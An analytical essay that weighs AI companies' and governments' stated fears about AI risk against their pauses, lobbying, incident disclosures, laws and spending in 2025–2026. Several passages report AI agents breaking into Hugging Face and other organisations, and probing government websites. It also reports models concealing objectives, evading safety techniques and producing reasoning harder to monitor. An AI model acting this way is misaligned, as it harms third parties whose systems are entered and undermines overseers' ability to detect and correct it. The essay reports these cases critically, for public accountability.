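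These episodes also bear on Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. OpenAI stopped major training twice without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and Anthropic did so on a smaller scale. A leading company can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain competitive. These pauses are weak evidence about whether it could stop for a year, which is closer to what a serious unsolved danger might require, and they don't show that pausing made rivals more careful. But they suggest that the companies can do more than they are prepared to promise.

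### Offers to slow down together

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in regardless of what anyone else did, but it didn't promise to slow down alone. According to ANI, Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

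An offer to slow down if others do is different from a promise to slow down. A company that believes in the danger but thinks it can't reduce it alone is right to make the offer. But the offer also appeals to a company that doesn't believe in the danger and expects someone to refuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint six-month pause would cost each company $2 billion. A company that expects the pause to save it $3 billion in losses from a catastrophe gains $1 billion if everyone agrees. A company that expects no such losses would lose the full $2 billion. But if offering to pause when all the others do brings it a reputational gain worth $100 million, it will still make the offer as long as it thinks the chance of universal agreement is below 5%.

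Zuckerberg's position therefore makes the other leaders' offers less informative, because they risk less by proposing a joint slowdown when it is less likely to happen. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he cited Meta's delay of a model when he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. He may think that each company can deal with the dangers of its own products. Meta would rank well below OpenAI and Anthropic in concern if judged by public warnings, but it also held back a model. The length of the delay and what Meta gave up by waiting would be better evidence of its concern than that ranking.

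The promise of embedded evaluators deserves more weight than the rest, since it doesn't depend on anyone else. Outsiders who work inside a company may discover things it would prefer to keep private. How much the company gives up depends on details such as whether the evaluators can see unreleased models, whether they can publish without permission and whether the company can dismiss them. If the company controls all three, it gives up very little.

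### Lobbying for and against binding rules

A law that binds every AI developer is an obvious remedy for companies that say they can't slow down alone. How they lobby on such a law is a useful test of whether they want everyone to slow down.

The first major test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and the state could have sued the developer over catastrophic harm. Three weeks after assuring US senators of OpenAI's dedication to safety, Kwon wrote to the bill's author to oppose it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

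A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic endorsed. It requires developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that documents it publishes meet such requirements, so the law requires little beyond what it already does. Supporting SB 53 therefore took little sacrifice from Anthropic and could even have helped it by burdening rivals that published less. Its qualified support for SB 1047 is better evidence of what it believes, because that bill carried a real risk of being sued.

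OpenAI's preference for national rules is harder to interpret. A company worried about being undercut would want a single federal standard, which would be simpler than 50 state ones and could cover every American competitor. But a federal standard could also replace stricter state laws with much weaker rules or none. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would have removed obligations without adding binding ones. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its stated position had clearly changed, but only after its agents had attacked another company and Congress had begun asking questions. Support for a particular bill with penalties would be more convincing, especially if OpenAI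 could not count on the bill failing.

The sums that companies and their executives put into elections are easier to compare:

| Who paid | Sum | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | More than $100 million at the launch of the fund Leading the Future in August 2025 | Candidates who favour light, national rules and oppose separate state laws |
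| Meta | Tens of millions of dollars, announced in September 2025 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million to the group Public First Action, in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is not strictly evidence about OpenAI, but it is awkward for a company to ask for binding rules while its president funds a campaign against many of the rules being proposed. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers.

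Anthropic gave its $20 million to the side one would expect from its public statements. In the same month, it dropped its promise to pause, partly on the grounds that governments had failed to act. The two decisions are consistent if the company really thinks that only collective rules can work. But it also raised about $30 billion from investors that month, 1,500 times as much as it gave. A company raising that much could easily spend $20 million on its reputation, or on getting rules that suit it better than its rivals, without expecting a catastrophe.

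## Whether AI developers say publicly what they know internally

Exxon's internal documents warned about climate change more frankly than its public statements did. Leaders of AI companies could likewise expect more danger than they admit publicly. They could also exaggerate the danger, because a company selling a powerful product may gain from making it seem more dangerous than it is.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

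Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, these people are more worried about AI than their public statements suggest.

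Two of his colleagues supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

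Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, but not that executives play it down. His estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't expect an even spread, since he added that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

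His number is no higher than the one his chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives in public. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). He would be hiding his fear only if his private estimate were well above 25%, or if he expected the catastrophe much sooner than he admits.

Even on Coxon's account, AI developers don't all believe the same thing. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That would be closer to an ordinary gap between what a company says and what its people believe, because OpenAI's leaders have signed and published warnings about extinction. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but felt they had to develop the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly.

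Coxon's behaviour doesn't fit well with critics' claim that AI companies advertise danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours established firms. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still holds OpenAI shares, but accusing both companies of recklessness would be unlikely to raise their price.

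Coxon made a sacrifice by leaving, which is evidence of what he himself believes but much weaker evidence about the executives. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he may have misread people or spoken mostly to those who agreed with him.

Coxon also published no documents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he hadn't described how decision-makers had disregarded warning signs, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Axios called the warnings impossible to validate, although its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly worried. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

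One internal message supports him. After his post, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report cited by Business Today. Staff evidently already talked this way among themselves, but the message doesn't show what executives said.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risk, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

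The month before, Vox had reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. While the practice lasted, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, used their own names while still working at Anthropic. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. These employees have made their concern public, so if there is an inverse gap at these companies, it is that their leaders are more worried than they say.

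### The founders' emails in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made public many of the founders' private messages, mostly from OpenAI's first years.

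In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also describes Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks.

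Three months before the email, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so the email does not reveal a fear that he denied in public. It is more useful as evidence of when he began to argue that someone would build the technology anyway. Anthropic now uses a similar argument against pausing alone. Altman was making it before OpenAI existed, which is some evidence against the suspicion that AI companies adopted it to protect their sales, though he was using it to propose a new AI project.

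The founders were less frank about why they favoured openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup". Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying that OpenAI might eventually hold back potentially dangerous technology. He didn't mention that openness helped with hiring, an omission that concerned OpenAI's motives rather than how much danger the founders expected.

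In a later exchange, Musk expressed the same fear in private as in public. In February 2023 Altman texted him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised, but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). He launched xAI the same year. At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that "despite these risks" he was building a company in the same field (ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)). He might answer that he wanted a safer competitor, the reason OpenAI's founders also gave for competing with Google.

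The trial settled very little about anyone's beliefs. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." On Musk's third day of testimony, she cut off his argument about extinction, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors decided only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on his allegations, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

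Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Her testimony is a reason to want documents as well as Altman's word, but it doesn't show that he overstated or understated the risks of AI.

The Massachusetts lawsuit against ExxonMobil has produced more relevant evidence than Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because it concerns what the company told people about climate change, while Musk accused OpenAI of betraying a charitable mission. A state or shareholder that accused an AI company of misdescribing its risks would have much more reason than Musk to ask what its executives privately expected.

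### When companies knew about incidents

The dates when a company discovered and disclosed an incident are easier to check than private fears. A delay between them means the company withheld bad news for that time. The delay should be counted from the discovery, because an incident that nobody noticed shows poor monitoring rather than concealment.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack was already public by then, so OpenAI had little chance to keep it quiet. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as separate reports by the research groups METR and Redwood. It deserves credit for letting outsiders examine an embarrassing failure.

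On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency. The first breach may have come more than three months before the announcement. How much that delay reflects on Anthropic's openness depends on when its staff recognised the breaches. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI's case involving a Medicare portal is more troubling. The company learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. In the meantime, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called for mandatory national AI regulation on 9 September. By 25 September it had also told the public that its agents had probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported.

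OpenAI may have needed the time to work out what its agents had done, or it may have known enough in August to warn officials and chosen to wait. The messages its engineers, lawyers and executives exchanged in those weeks would show which it was.

Google confirmed an incident of its own after a press report, so its confirmation doesn't show whether it would have told the public unprompted.

### Bad news the companies published themselves

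AI companies also volunteer findings that make them look bad. Anthropic published an unusually long list of such findings on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the American public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

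Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledged people had raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of fear. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so a company's lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk would be true whether Anthropic's directors put the chance at 0.1% or 25%, so it is less informative than Hubinger's posts.

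Some narrower admissions are harder to dismiss. Anthropic said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. It also said its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

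OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Developers read the steps a model writes before it answers, partly to catch it planning something it shouldn't. If those steps become less informative, developers are more likely to miss such plans.

A company that wanted to seem powerful might announce that its product could end the world, but it has less reason to tell customers and investors that it is getting worse at checking the product. Developers' disclosures of this problem are therefore fairly good evidence that their warnings are not only marketing. The disclosures are also evidence against an Exxon-style policy of emphasising only the reassuring uncertainties.

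Exxon's scientists published accurate climate research while the company's leaders told the public that nobody could be sure. An AI company could do the same, and to check, a researcher would have to compare its technical reports with what it tells a much wider audience. Anthropic's founders did at least mention both harms and benefits in their letter to prospective shareholders, writing that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good".

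### Is progress "drastically faster"?

One of Anthropic's statements may overstate the danger. In his September essay calling for a slower pace, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI progress as "drastically faster". But in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

The two statements are about different things. AI progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, hire more people, or use AI to help with the research. The system card covers only the help from AI, at one company, and its test is whether that help has doubled the pace of progress and kept it there. If progress became 80% faster and AI caused half of the increase, Amodei could reasonably call the change drastic and the card would still be right.

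Another Anthropic figure shows how AI can take over a lot of work without doubling the pace. In a September post, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everyone else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, so the pace would rise by about 35%. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

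There would be a real contradiction if Amodei meant that AI had already more than doubled Anthropic's own pace for a sustained period. Hubinger's remark that self-improvement is happening "faster than we thought" doesn't settle this, because he was comparing progress with Anthropic's expectations, not with its earlier pace.

Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents directed by an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet, according to Mint, or parts of it, according to Business Today. The time frame makes this forecast easier to check than "drastically faster", but if no takeover happened, he could still say that the capability existed and nobody had used it.

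### Research that stayed inside

The clearest accusation that an AI company held back research on harm concerns jobs. In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI could damage the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, partly because of this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was under growing pressure to advocate for the company.

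OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and broadened the team's work, and that its research covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research on them. That is a reasonable aim, but OpenAI could do both, so it doesn't answer the complaint. Its managers may also have thought some of the unpublished work was poor, but outsiders would need to read the drafts to judge.

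The dispute suggests that a company could be open about extinction risk and guarded about more immediate harms such as job losses. A warning about superintelligence can make a product sound impressive, while a study showing that it puts people out of work may drive away customers and weaken the company's political support. Amodei, however, has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Axios.

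### The records that could settle it

AI company leaders and senior staff state serious fears in public, and their companies publish some unflattering findings. Both facts are well documented. The claims that executives fear more than they admit and that OpenAI suppressed unwelcome research remain allegations. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more partly supports Coxon's claim about the executives, but neither man has produced a private estimate that contradicts a public one.

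The most useful record would be a dated estimate of catastrophic risk in a board paper or an executive's messages, which outsiders could compare with what the same person said publicly that month. A higher private estimate would show that the person understated the risk in public, and a much lower one would support the critics who suspect hype. Drafts of public statements would also help, especially if someone had removed a warning and explained why. Exxon's 1988 memo proposing to "emphasize the uncertainty" is so damaging because it records a strategy as well as an opinion about the science.

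Anthropic's share sale could eventually expose such records. If shareholders lose money and sue over the prospectus, and a judge lets the case go ahead, their lawyers can ask what the directors believed when they approved the words "catastrophic or existential risks".

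## Governments' statements on AI risk and their laws and spending

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued a joint declaration on AI. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promised to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. Like the extinction statement that the heads of AI companies signed in May 2023, the declaration is weak evidence of how much danger its signatories saw. Governments' later laws and spending are better evidence, but they are harder to interpret than a country's emissions.

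### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Three more summits followed, and their texts became less specific about severe risks:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it contained on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A warning of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China | A plan to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards |
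| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | A brief reference to the earlier summits, with no warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary initiatives, many of them about spreading AI's benefits |

The Seoul plan to agree on thresholds was the closest the summits came to a pledge that outsiders could check. The thresholds would have shown when governments considered a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Ministers hoped to make progress on them before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

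The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, and a count of signatures would not show this difference. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement did too little about national security.

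### What Trump said and what he signed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Most of the order concerned federal agencies rather than companies, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

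His administration published its own AI Action Plan that July. It treated winning the AI race as "a national security and economic imperative", in the words of GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. One of the accompanying executive orders was meant to speed up data centre construction (Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). But the plan also called for federal testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

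Trump has mostly dismissed the danger. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

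Three months earlier, on 2 June, Trump had taken a more cautious step by signing an order under which companies can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how the order came about. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was apparently very good at finding weaknesses in software. Soon afterwards the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China, and he signed the new version without a ceremony.

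Compliance with the order is voluntary and a 30-day review is a small burden on companies, so the order doesn't show that the administration would give up much for safety. But a president who only wanted to look careful would presumably have held the ceremony. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Trump's "hoax" remark and the June order addressed different risks, so they conflict less than they may seem to. Trump was dismissing the idea of a machine takeover, while the White House described the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and the government's own computers from cyberattacks. A government that defends its own networks keeps most of the benefit, as an oil company does when it raises its own platform. The order is evidence that officials took cyberattacks seriously, but it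 reveals very little about what they thought of the risk of extinction.

After his party lost both houses of Congress in November's elections, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. He added that he didn't want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The election is a more likely reason for his softer tone than a new view of the risk, although *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had already reported in September that Trump was not against some guardrails.

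### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

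At first nobody could have said whether a company was keeping the accord. That changed on 3 December, when officials met the companies and announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
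| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines are much closer than those of most climate pledges, and the same people will still be in charge when the dates arrive. But the announcement doesn't specify the minimum standards or what an auditor may see. A company could hire an auditor by December 31, show it very little and still meet the first deadline. CNA reports no penalty for missing either date.

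The accord is also better evidence of the companies' beliefs about risk than of the administration's, because the companies will pay for the auditors and controls, while the administration gave up almost nothing by asking for them.

### State laws, and Washington's resistance to them

Illinois, New York and California have passed AI laws. California's SB 53 is a disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents.

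The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill in the state that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

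The administration's opposition to the Utah bill is better evidence of its views than the failure to pass a federal law. Free-riding could explain that failure, but not an attempt to stop another legislature from acting. Officials must have thought that the bill would prevent little harm, or that even modest duties would set the US back too far in the race with China. They could be that worried about the race and still take the danger from AI seriously.

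Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until the country had a federal agency to protect the public from it.

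The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

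They have also promised inquiries into whether AI companies disclosed safety incidents. The inquiries that had begun by the end of November mostly concerned Nvidia and chip sales to China. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Politicians therefore have a good reason to sound worried about AI whether or not they are, and a vote for a law with penalties would be better evidence of their concern than the promises.

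### Did the United States and China hold their exchange?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". Only the White House used "Super Intelligence" in the dialogue's name.

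Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, so some exchange took place on time. But neither The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a separate session where officials compared testing methods. The warning channel was not ready either. The governments had agreed only in principle to explore it, and its scope was unclear.

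The United States and China may find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Washington would badly want a way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

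The meeting's most concrete result was an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more, at least as Bessent described it, but it requires very little change from either army today, because human commanders still launch major operations. Keeping it would become a sacrifice if one side came to believe that fully autonomous weapons would win a war.

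In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounds more worried than Trump, but China is behind in the AI race, and a country that is behind may favour joint limits because they would slow the leader.

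### The European Union's two timetables

The EU has the strongest binding rules on the most capable models. Under its AI Act, developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their largest general-purpose models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

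In the same summer the EU also postponed the law's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. These were due to apply from August 2026. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Officials argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Most of the duties the EU postponed deal with discrimination, faulty products and similar harms, so the delay does not by itself show a retreat from concern about catastrophe. The EU kept the rules aimed at the most dangerous models on schedule. However, European governments have less to lose from those rules than Washington would, because most of the companies they restrict are American. The Commission's response to a European developer that breaks the same rules would be a better test of its concern.

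### Britain's missing bill

Britain set up the world's first government AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test advanced models for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, often before release. They depend on companies for access and can't stop a company from releasing a model that worries them.

The governing Labour Party promised more than this in its 2024 manifesto, which committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The promise is one of the few about AI that are specific enough to compare directly with a government's conduct.

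The British government may have decided that the institute's tests work well enough, or that a law would drive away investment and annoy the US government. It still pays for the institute, which suggests that it hasn't simply lost interest in the risk. But testing leaves the company to decide what to do about a dangerous model, so Britain has paid for information about the danger and put off the harder step of acting on it.

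### China's rules and targets

China calls for international control of AI and has binding rules at home. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a world AI cooperation organisation, based in Shanghai, in 2025. Companies generally have to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering chatbots to the Chinese public, so Trump's claim in November that "China has no guardrails" is wrong.

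The Chinese rules are a poor measure of how much the government fears catastrophe, though. Many of them control what a chatbot may say about politics, and a government that wants to censor the internet would have adopted those anyway. A rule would be better evidence of that fear if it stopped a Chinese company from training a powerful model because the model might escape control or help someone make a weapon.

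China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan set a goal for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government has no comparable target for reducing catastrophic risk. That may be partly because adoption is easier to count, but officials who have to meet numerical targets will usually put them ahead of goals without numbers.

### Public money on each side

Governments spend far more on building AI than on examining its dangers. Canada's 2024 budget gives the cleanest comparison because it contained both sums.

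| Government | Safety institute | Computing and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million (2024) | C$2 billion for AI computing (2024) |
| United Kingdom | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute (2023) | £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold (2025) |
| United States | Up to $10 million (2024) | $39 billion in grants for chip factories of all kinds (2022) |

Canada set aside 40 times as much for computing as for its safety institute. The American ratio is far larger but less informative, because chip factories also supply cars and phones. China launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in 2025, and the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, to be raised partly from private investors. Neither China nor the EU has a separate public budget for a safety institute that could fairly be compared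 with these sums.

The ratios of spending on chips to spending on model testing exaggerate how much more governments care about developing AI than about its risks. Chips are expensive, while a testing team needs mainly salaries and some computing time. Doubling an institute's budget would not make anyone safer if companies refused to let its staff see their models. It would be more revealing to know whether an institute had asked for money to run tests it considered necessary, and what ministers replied.

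### No tonne for AI risk

Analysts can convert most national climate pledges into tonnes of carbon dioxide and add them up. AI policy has no common unit, so they cannot add British safety tests to European fines, or calculate how far a government has fallen short of what it promised at Bletchley.

Scholars have tried to compare the arrangements by judgement instead. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) writes that research on AI governance has "no common standard for comparison". He asked the same six questions about six arrangements, including the EU's law, Britain's institute and the companies' voluntary commitments, and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. One question was whether outsiders had enough authority to correct or halt an AI system.

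Such ratings at least let other researchers point to the particular answers they dispute. But Rost made all 36 judgements himself, and he left out China because he couldn't read its regulations in Chinese. His scale also measures the quality of institutions, which is different from how worried a government is, because a worried government can design a bad institution.

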